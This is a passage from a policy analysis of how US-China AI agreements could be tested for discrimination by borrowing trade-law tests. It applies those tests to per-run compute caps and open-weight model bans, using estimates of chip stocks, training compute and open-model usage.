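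Chinese developers could likewise switch to closed models, but their shortage of chips would make this harder. The parties should apply whatever principle they choose to both the cap and the open-weight ban. If Beijing argues that a cap is fair because it depends only on size, Washington can use the same reasoning to defend an open-weight ban, which depends only on a business model.

### Where the purpose of a rule comes in

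Neither the diagonal nor the asymmetric test accounts for a rule's purpose. Trade law does, but at a stage that depends on the treaty. The flavour ban fell under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards and makes purpose part of the test for discrimination. Under that agreement, harm to imports is not discrimination if it "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction".

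The GATT treats harm to imports and the justification for it as separate questions, as *EC–Seal Products* (2014) confirmed. The European Union had banned seal products, with exceptions that included one for small hunts to manage marine resources. According to the panel's reasoning, reproduced in the blog post *GATT Article III:4*, the terms of this exception excluded the vast majority of Canadian and Norwegian products, while virtually all domestic products were likely to qualify. The Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that it should consider whether a legitimate distinction explained this difference before finding less favourable treatment. Under the GATT, harm to the competitive opportunities of imports is enough for that finding, and the government must then justify the measure under a separate list of exceptions. Du notes that this list is closed and decades old, whereas the agreement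 on product standards leaves the range of legitimate aims open.

The later palm oil disputes have not settled the matter. Malaysia and Indonesia challenged EU limits on counting palm oil biofuel towards renewable energy targets. In 2024 the panel on Malaysia's complaint accepted that the EU could pursue climate aims this way, but faulted how it had designed and administered parts of the scheme. *USTR's View of Non-Discrimination*, a blog post, quotes an American statement criticising a palm oil panel for following the Appellate Body's "stems exclusively" test. The United States wants panels to ask whether factors unrelated to foreign origin explain the harm, such as a rational relationship between the measure and its purpose. This is close to the old reading of the Dominican ruling. The United States also objects to adjudicators balancing a measure's harm against its contribution to its goal,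 which it considers a job for policymakers. *USTR's View* is sympathetic to some of this, but doubts that anyone can assess a measure's purpose without considering what it contributes.

The GATT's order suits an AI negotiation better. If the parties establish the unequal effect first, they have an estimate of each side's loss even when the rule turns out to be justified, and they may need that estimate to agree on compensation. If they consider the rule's purpose earlier, they can accept a strong safety argument and end the discussion before anyone has measured the burden. Evidence about the risks of large training runs or open models comes in later, when the parties decide whether an unequal effect is justified.

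### Which developers and models to compare

Every group test depends on a comparator. Diebold describes three ways tribunals have chosen one. Some relied on the products' formal characteristics. An early GATT panel, for example, treated pilchards, herring and sprats as unlike, even though all three were sold as sardines. Others looked at whether the products compete. Still others defined likeness by the purpose of the rule, so a panel judging an environmental measure would compare products by their environmental impact.

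Choosing comparators by their formal characteristics can make a comparison far too broad as well as too narrow. In an investment dispute between the American oil company Occidental and Ecuador, the tribunal compared oil exporters with exporters of flowers, seafood and bananas because all of them exported. Diebold objects that these companies did not compete with each other. He thinks the tribunal should have asked whether the tax treatment of oil exporters was unnecessarily burdensome.

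Whether an open-weight ban counts as discriminatory can depend on which models negotiators treat as alike. A Chinese open model and an American closed model of similar ability are unlike by a formal criterion, since users can download only one of them. On that view, the ban treats all open models equally, and China has no complaint. If the criterion is competition, the two models are alike if a software company would happily use either to write code, and the ban puts the Chinese developer at a disadvantage. If the criterion is the purpose of the ban, they may be unlike, because only the American developer can cut off a dangerous user.

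Competition is the best starting point for both rules. The Appellate Body also started there when it compared clove and menthol cigarettes. Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States* explains that health risks could matter to likeness only to the extent that they affected competition between the products. Under this approach, a party defending an open-weight ban can still argue that open models are more dangerous, but it has to support that argument with evidence when it justifies the ban, and can't avoid the comparison with closed models just by asserting a difference in risk.

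Defining the groups by competition also keeps them from being too wide. Suppose a cap stops four of 50 American developers and no Chinese ones. It leaves 92 percent of the American developers unaffected, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But the other 46 may be small companies with no plans for a leading model. If the four account for 80 percent of planned American training compute, the cap leaves only 20 percent of that compute unaffected, compared with 100 percent in China. The appropriate group is the developers who compete to build the most capable models, and a negotiator should be suspicious of a wider group that makes the effect disappear.

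Trade law offers less help with security. Customers may regard two models as substitutes when a defence ministry does not, and a model with few customers may matter a great deal to an intelligence agency. The parties should therefore also compare models with similar military or intelligence uses, even if those models do not compete in the same market.

### Weighing the factors

Instead of choosing between strict tests, Diebold would weigh several factors, including how closely the affected companies compete, what aspect of competition the rule affects, how large the extra burden is, and how it is divided between foreign and domestic companies. He also considers how quickly and cheaply a company could adapt, what the rule is for, and how it is connected to that purpose. The more closely the companies compete, the fewer foreign companies would have to be harmed for him to find discrimination.

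On these factors, the United States has a serious complaint about the cap in the invented example. The leading laboratories compete closely, the cap restricts the quality of their best models, and it stops four American developers for every Chinese one. The developers it stops could use their spare compute to train more models below the cap or to serve more users, but neither would fully replace a stronger model. The open-weight ban, which China complains about, has a more uneven effect than the cap, but it still lets developers train the model and sell access to it. The strength of China's complaint therefore depends on how well the affected developers could switch to selling access. Each rule's purpose may or may not outweigh these factors.

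| Test | Per-run cap stopping 4 of 10 US and 1 of 10 Chinese developers | Open-weight ban stopping 2 of 10 US and 8 of 10 Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Both countries can complain | Both countries can complain |
| Asymmetric impact | The United States can complain | China can complain |
| Four-fifths rule | Flags the effect on the United States (67%) | Flags the effect on China (25%) |
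| Dominican bond, origin reading | No discrimination if size explains the gap | No discrimination if the choice to publish explains the gap |
| Dominican bond, causation reading | The United States can complain | China can complain |
| Diebold's factors | Favour the United States before purpose is considered | Favour China, less so if developers can easily sell access |

Diebold wants treaties to list the factors and let adjudicators weigh them. The United States and China are unlikely to give a tribunal that power over their AI policies, and without a tribunal, each government would give most weight to the factors that help it. The list is more useful as a check that negotiators haven't overlooked something. They should use the asymmetric impact test for the initial verdict on a shared rule, and agree on a numerical trigger before either side knows the results.

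The diagonal test is more useful once the agreement is in force. Diebold observes that it suits decisions about a single company better than general regulations. If an inspectorate refuses a Chinese laboratory an exemption it granted to an American laboratory in the same position, that one unexplained difference is enough to require an answer, and China shouldn't have to show that Chinese developers as a group are worse off.

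## Measuring whom a compute limit binds

Testing whether compute limits burden American laboratories more than Chinese ones takes two measurements. The first is how many AI chips each country has, which matters for a freeze on chip stocks. The second is how much compute each country's developers put into a single model, which matters for a cap on each training run. The United States leads on both, but the evidence on chips is much better than the evidence on training runs.

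### Who has the chips

Many public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI chips, data centres and models. In October 2026 it used customs records and domestic production figures to work out where the world's AI chips had gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

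Other methods put China's share of the world's AI computing power between 5 and 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 percent. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only large computing clusters and found that about 75 percent of their performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

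The American lead is therefore about fivefold, sevenfold or fourteenfold, depending on the method. Negotiators should pick the estimate that matches what their draft would limit. They should use the customs estimate if the draft freezes chips within each country's territory, and the ownership estimate plus an allowance for what it misses if the draft freezes chips owned by each country's companies.

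The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent if its output is at the top of the confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the supply of memory, currently the main limit on its production, by adding up how many chips of each type that memory could support.

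The 25-to-1 ratio compares Nvidia with Huawei, so it only approximates the gap between the two countries. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and some of Nvidia's chips go to customers outside the United States. The conversion also uses peak speeds, and Huawei's chips probably reach a smaller share of their peak in practice than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. The true gap between the countries could be somewhat larger or smaller than 25 to 1, but no plausible correction would close it.

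In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, and estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that the power available for computing. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the buildings, assuming chips were installed four months after sale.

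They estimated that 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

### The largest training runs

A country with many chips may not use them all to train one model, so judging whom a per-run cap binds requires estimates of the compute used in individual training runs. The table shows some of Epoch AI's published estimates for models released up to December 2025, with Epoch's confidence label for each.

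| Model | Developer | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | US | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | US | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | US | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | China | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
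| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | China | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |

The Chinese estimates are generally firmer because most of these models are open-weight. Anyone can see how many parameters an open-weight model has, and its developer often publishes the amount of training data, so outsiders can estimate the compute with the usual formula. Developers of closed models disclose neither number, and Epoch AI has no compute figure for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. Grok 4 is therefore the largest known training run, but other American laboratories may have exceeded it without disclosing it.

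The size of the American lead depends heavily on which models one compares. Grok 4 took 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and 125 times as much as DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-5 took only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max. The worked example below uses a tenfold lead because it is a convenient round number within this range.

It would also be a mistake to assume that Chinese developers have trained smaller models because they could not train larger ones. If the Horinger campus ran at 40 percent of its peak speed for 90 days, it would perform:

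81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is half of Grok 4's training compute and 17 times Qwen3-Max's. Forty percent may be too high for Huawei's chips, but even at 20 percent the campus would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The campus serves many customers, and giving all of it to one model for three months would be expensive, but a Chinese developer with enough government backing could probably do it. Whether a cap of 10²⁶ binds China therefore depends partly on what Chinese developers intend, so negotiators should ask for their planned runs instead of relying on a list of past ones.

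### Calculating the compute a cap takes away

A developer's burden under a per-run cap can be expressed as the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute that it gives up on its largest run:

burden = log₁₀(planned run ÷ cap), or 0 if the planned run is below the cap

A burden of 0.3 means that the developer must train with half the compute it had planned, a burden of 1 means a tenth, and a burden of 2 means a hundredth.

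The measure uses a logarithm because models tend to improve by roughly similar steps each time training compute is multiplied by ten, not each time a developer adds a fixed amount. In percentage terms, a developer that gives up 90 percent of a run and one that gives up 99.8 percent of a run of the same size seem to have lost about the same, but the first can still train a model with 50 times more compute than the second. Counting the FLOP lost exaggerates differences instead, because the country with the larger runs will nearly always seem to be the only one that matters.

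Suppose an American laboratory plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, and a Chinese laboratory plans one a tenth as large, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese figure is illustrative and is about three times the estimate for Qwen3-Max.

| Per-run cap (FLOP) | US burden | Chinese burden | Difference | US run ÷ Chinese run under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
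| 10²⁶ | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1 |

A cap of 10²⁶ binds only the American laboratory, which gives up four fifths of its planned compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). Its lead shrinks from tenfold to twofold. A cap of 10²⁴ binds both laboratories, and both give up nearly all of their planned compute. Their training runs are then the same size.

Once the cap binds both sides, lowering it further adds equally to both burdens, so the difference between them stops growing. If the planned US and Chinese runs are U and K and the cap is C, the difference is log₁₀(U ÷ C) − log₁₀(K ÷ C), which equals log₁₀(U ÷ K) whatever the cap is. A per-run cap can therefore burden the United States more than China by at most the size of the American lead, which here is one order of magnitude.

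This matters in a negotiation because the two sides can accurately describe the same low cap in different ways. China can say that it is making a real sacrifice by giving up 1.7 orders of magnitude, a fiftyfold cut. The United States can say that it is also giving up its whole lead. At 10²⁶, by contrast, China gives up nothing under these plans except the option of a larger run later.

Even a large error in the compute estimates may not change which country a cap binds. If Grok 4 took a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates, the American burden under a cap of 10²⁶ would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, but the cap would still bind the United States and not China. If the Chinese laboratory secretly planned a run of 2 × 10²⁶, though, its burden would rise from 0 to 0.3, and the claim that the cap binds only Americans would be false.

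The formula also overstates what a developer loses, because the developer keeps the chips that a cancelled run would have used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and split them roughly evenly between research and serving users. Most of the research share probably goes to experiments rather than final training runs. An American laboratory under a low cap would lose its lead in run size, but it could still use its chips for experiments and for serving users, so it would keep some of its advantage.

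### How long the difference lasts

For the roughly fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the largest runs in both countries keep growing fivefold a year and the cap stays where it is, the Chinese run reaches the cap some time after the American one. The delay is:

log(size of the American lead) ÷ log(yearly growth)

For a tenfold lead and fivefold annual growth, that is 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. It would be 20 months with fourfold growth and 15 months with sixfold growth.

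In the example, a year of that period has already passed, because American runs would have exceeded 10²⁶ a year before they reached 5 × 10²⁶. The cap binds both countries after another five months.

The burdens remain unequal after that point. After three more years of fivefold annual growth, the American laboratory would have planned a run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the Chinese one a run of about 6 × 10²⁷. Under a cap of 10²⁶, their burdens would be 2.8 and 1.8. The cap binds only the United States for a short period, but the United States forgoes its lead for as long as the cap lasts.

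Chinese runs may well grow more slowly than this. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its August 2025 update, V3.1, took only slightly more, at 3.6 × 10²⁴. If the largest Chinese run only doubled every year, it would need more than three years to close a tenfold gap, and the cap would bind only American developers for most of the life of many agreements. The same happens if the parties raise the cap every year to keep up with progress, because a cap that rises fivefold a year never binds a Chinese developer whose largest run starts below it and grows at the same rate.

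The published estimates stop in December 2025, so growth has probably already made them out of date. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about 17 months ago. If the trend has continued, the largest American run is now around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same calculation for Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, gives about 10²⁶ for China. A cap of 10²⁶ would then be 1.7 orders of magnitude below the largest American run and would only just be starting to bind China. This extrapolation is shaky for closed models, but it is still more likely to be right than the assumption that nothing has grown since 2025, which a negotiator would be making by relying on the published estimates alone.

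### Caps, freezes, cuts and halts

So far, the claim that compute limits burden the United States more than China holds only for per-run caps, and other compute limits work differently.

An equal percentage cut preserves the American lead in chips, just as a stock freeze does. If both countries switch off half of their chips, the American share falls from 72 to 36 percent of today's computing power and the Chinese share from 10 to 5 percent, so the ratio is still about seven to one. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably say that either rule would make American superiority permanent.

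Yet when the burden of a freeze is measured against the projected path, it falls more heavily on the country that would have grown faster, regardless of who is ahead. A country whose stock would have tripled over the next year gives up log₁₀(3), or about 0.5 orders of magnitude, and a country whose stock would have doubled gives up about 0.3. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. China's share of owned chips has been falling, so its stock has been growing more slowly than the American one. If that continues, the United States would lose more growth under a freeze but keep its lead, so both countries could reasonably object.

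A freeze would also take some time to restrain the leading American laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share was 20 percent and nearly all of it was in the United States, they used a little over a quarter of the American stock. They could then more than triple their computing power under a freeze by outbidding other American users. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so it could keep up that pace for most of a year.

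A freeze would still allow very large training runs. OpenAI could have trained a model with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the compute used to train Grok 4, by running half of the chips it had at the end of 2025 for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak performance.

The wording of a freeze can also shift its burden. If it limits the number of chips instead of total computing power, a country may replace old chips with better ones. An American company could then increase its computing power by swapping an H100 for Nvidia's newer B300, which is about 2.5 times as powerful. A Chinese company limited to domestic chips would have to use Huawei's Ascend 950, which has about half the computing power of an H100.

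A production halt goes further and stops anyone from making new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which included caps on chip production. They think a complete halt would be feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines for producing both.

The usual Chinese objection to a halt is that it would stop whichever side is trying to catch up. The United States would keep the large stock of chips it has already bought, while China would lose the chance to build one. The objection has some merit. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. A halt would end that progress.

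But China is not currently catching up in total computing power. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, its output could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, because Nvidia's chips are improving as well. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and most of these chips go to the United States. A halt would stop that growth. On these forecasts, a halt in the next few years would leave China with more computing power relative to the United States than it would otherwise have had. It would leave China worse off only over a longer period, if Chinese chipmakers would eventually have closed the gap. Beijing may believe that they would, and it may also prefer a poor chance of catching up over a guarantee that it never will.

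A halt also differs from a freeze in that existing chips can still change hands. If American companies outbid everyone else for used chips, the American share would rise even though nobody was making new ones.

| Limit | Effect on the American lead | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap below the largest US run | Shrinks the lead in run size, and removes it once the cap binds both | United States |
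| Stock freeze | Preserves the lead in chips | The country whose stock would have grown faster, recently the United States |
| Equal percentage cut | Preserves the lead in chips | Neither in proportion, the United States in number of chips |
| Production halt | Preserves the lead in chips, unless existing chips change hands | The United States in the next few years, possibly China later |

Even an equal percentage cut may not feel equal. If both countries switch off half of their chips, each gives up the same 0.3 orders of magnitude of computing power. But if each must keep a certain amount for hospitals, banks and its armed forces, the country with the smaller stock has less left over for everything else.

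### Where proposals and laws put the threshold

Published treaty proposals set very different per-run caps. One of the strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute holds that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

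Every model in the table of training runs is above the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement. Grok 4's training compute exceeds it by 2.7 orders of magnitude, Qwen3-Max's by 1.2, and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.6. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they accept this because they consider the alternative, a race to superintelligence, far more dangerous for everyone.

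At the other end, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. No run that Epoch AI has estimated exceeds it. But if American runs have followed the trend to about 5 × 10²⁷, the ceiling would now reduce the largest American runs by 0.7 orders of magnitude and would not affect Chinese runs.

A looser cap can have a more one-sided effect than a stricter one. Any cap between the largest American and Chinese training runs binds only the United States, while a much lower cap binds both countries. An American negotiator who wants China to give something up too may therefore do better with a lower cap. That is a poor reason to choose a threshold, though, because the level should depend on how dangerous the models are.

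Two existing laws show what compute thresholds do in practice. Both impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold but don't cap compute, so developers give up no compute and their burden is the cost of compliance. The laws are still useful because the same text applies to American and Chinese companies.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

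California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The leading AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. By Epoch AI's estimates for models released up to December 2025, the European threshold covers three of these US developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and one of the Chinese developers (Alibaba). The Californian threshold covers only xAI among the eight.

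The American counts are almost certainly too low. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A tenth of them, running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak, would perform nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same calculation gives more than 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic and more than 5 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI. All three companies could easily have trained models of that size, though this doesn't prove that they did. The real number of American developers above both thresholds may be four.

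The four-fifths rule from American employment law flags both thresholds because each leaves American developers uncovered at less than 80 percent of the Chinese rate. On the published estimates, the European threshold leaves 25 percent of the American group and 75 percent of the Chinese group uncovered, a ratio of 33 percent. The Californian threshold leaves 75 and 100 percent uncovered, a ratio of 75 percent, just under the cutoff. If all four American developers are above both thresholds, both ratios fall to zero. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because each group has only four developers and a single company changes its group's rate by 25 percentage points.

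The European count is probably changing quickly. A developer that trains with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and increases its training compute fivefold a year passes 10²⁵ in about seven months. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all near 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, so any of them that grew at that rate would have crossed the European threshold during 2026. California's threshold is ten times higher and would take another 17 months to reach.

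California's revenue test looks neutral but may widen the difference. It exempts none of the leading American laboratories. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, had reached $30 billion by the end of the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the six leading Chinese AI companies together have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The test would still cover Alibaba, because it counts the revenue of the whole group. But it might exempt an independent Chinese start-up, even one that trained a model as large as an American one. If negotiators copied this test into a treaty, they would exempt companies that are small partly because they lack chips, which Beijing would welcome and Washington might not.

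### Is FLOP the right thing to measure?

All of these calculations use training compute as a proxy for model capability, which is what developers really want. It may be a poor proxy, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. A laboratory may therefore give up a lot of compute without losing much capability.

Epoch AI's own data support the objection. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-5 scores 150 and Grok 4 scores 147, although GPT-5 was trained with less than a seventh as much compute. DeepSeek-R1 scores about the same as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which uses compute not counted in the training figure. Even so, ranking these models by training compute would not rank them correctly by capability.

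The gap between the countries is also smaller in capability than in compute. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If the size of training runs alone determined capability, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about 17 months behind. Chinese developers have evidently made up part of the difference in other ways.

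Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues in reply that efficiency helps a developer with little compute catch up only if it helps that developer more than its rivals. If everyone learns the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

The article considers ways a poorer laboratory might gain more. The laboratory could invent better methods, and a shortage of chips does push researchers to be economical. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and richer laboratories have more of it and can pay for more of the best researchers. The poorer laboratory could also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy back, and they move further ahead during the months a new training run takes. Distillation is the most promising of these options and might cut the compute needed several-fold. The article tentatively concludes that all this narrows a tenfold gap but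 probably doesn't close it.

That explanation of the present gap seems about right, and it fits the seven-month lag fairly well. It also means that compute is a better guide to whom a cap binds than to how much capability that developer loses. A cap is written in FLOP, so whether it binds depends only on FLOP. The loss of capability depends on how well the developer can compensate for the compute it gives up.

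Adding efficiency to the formula shows why this matters for the United States in particular. Suppose a Chinese laboratory gets three times as much out of each FLOP as its American rival. A tenfold American lead in compute is then an effective lead of only 3.3. Under a cap that binds both, they use the same number of FLOP, and the Chinese laboratory comes out ahead by a factor of three. If the two laboratories are equally efficient, the original result stands. American laboratories would still have more chips for experiments, so they might become the more efficient side and regain, through better methods, some of the advantage they lost when the cap limited their scale.

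Efficiency gains also weaken a cap over time, even if they benefit both countries equally. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP they propose will become more capable as algorithms and data improve, so they would also restrict some AI research. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall.

The parties to a cap might then have to lower it to keep the same level of safety, which would change how much it restricts each side. In the worked example, lowering the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP reduces the American laboratory's largest run by one more order of magnitude. It also restricts the Chinese laboratory for the first time, by 0.7 orders of magnitude. China might sign the higher cap because it doesn't restrict Chinese developers, and find a few years later that keeping the agreement effective means giving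 up most of the compute in its largest run.

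## Measuring whom an open-weight restriction binds

A ban on publishing model weights looks like a compute cap in reverse, since it stops mainly Chinese developers where the cap stops mainly American ones. But a laboratory that may not train a large model has no model to sell, while a laboratory that may not publish one can still charge for access to it. Counting the releases that a ban would stop shows whom it binds, but not how much each developer loses. That loss is:

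burden = value of publishing the model − value of the best option the rule leaves

The burden is zero for a developer that would have kept its model closed anyway. For developers that would have released their weights, the best remaining option is usually a hosted service or a weaker open model.

### Who publishes what

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, Ergo scored 323, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Closed models had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier and Ergo's level 177 days earlier, so China led the United States in open models by about three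 months.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests. If so, a treaty that relied on those tests could ban open models that are less capable than their scores suggest.

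Developers in both countries publish weights, though not always for free. The licence terms below come mostly from a Harvard lecture (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). Amazon's terms come from a discussion of Ergo (Lambert 2026, *Podcast #21*).

| Developer | Country | Open-weight models | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | Hosting services above $20 million need a separate agreement |
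| MiniMax | China | M3 | Separate agreement above $20 million a year |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek family | Permissive |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen family | Permissive |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Revenue sharing |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | Hosting services above $20 million need a separate agreement |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-OSS | Permissive |
| Google | US | Gemma 4 | Permissive |

OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models well below their best, so a ban with a high threshold would have little effect on them. Moonshot publishes its best models. Alibaba has switched between publishing its best models and keeping them closed. ByteDance has historically kept its strongest Doubao models closed, and a ban would also have little effect on a Chinese company that does this.

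American open-weight releases have changed quickly. In each of the first seven months of 2026, Chinese laboratories' largest new open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion, according to a Hugging Face report summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Ergo has about a trillion. Nvidia released Nemotron 4 Super on the same day as Ergo, and the American start-up Thinking Machines had released Inkling 2 Small in November. A negotiator who relied on data from the summer would underestimate what American developers could lose.

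### What the download figures leave out

Chinese models have a large lead in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times, or 56 and 35 percent of the total. Chinese models were also the base for 70 percent of the new fine-tuned versions that other developers uploaded in February. Hugging Face (2026) gives China a smaller share, 41 percent of a year's downloads, but about half of the platform's downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear country.

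Download counts are an imperfect measure of how many people use a model. An automated testing system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that copies a model to its own servers once and then serves a million customers adds only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that other measures of use follow the same trend.

If a ban applies only above a capability threshold, a bigger problem is that most downloads are of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads, and that lead comes from its small models. A ban on the most capable models would not affect nearly all of these downloads. It would hurt Moonshot, whose downloads are a small fraction of Alibaba's, much more than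 negotiators would expect from the national totals.

Usage data give large models more weight. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November. Chinese models processed 111 trillion, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that seven of the ten most used models there in August were Chinese models with open weights. However, OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for models, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. A Chinese developer may also earn nothing from a request to its model, because another company can run the published weights and keep the payment.

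For a different sample, Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then trained a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. The classifier was 89 percent accurate. Of the papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 44 percent used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen.

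These users are concentrated in China. In Dunivin's adjusted estimates for 2026, Chinese open models appear in 37 percent of single-family papers from Chinese institutions but only 9 percent of those with no link to China. Other open models appear in 15 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second. Researchers outside China thus use non-Chinese open models about twice as often as Chinese ones, so a ban on all open models would hurt them more by removing American and European models than by removing Chinese ones. However, scientists are not typical customers, and their papers appear months after they choose a model.

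### Why a shortage of chips favours publishing

Suppose customers want 100 units of a model's output and pay $1 for each. A developer with enough chips to supply all 100 earns $100 if it keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, competing hosts take 40 units and its revenue falls to $60. A second developer has an equally good model but chips for only 30 units. It earns $30 whether or not it publishes the weights, because it can't supply the other 70 anyway.

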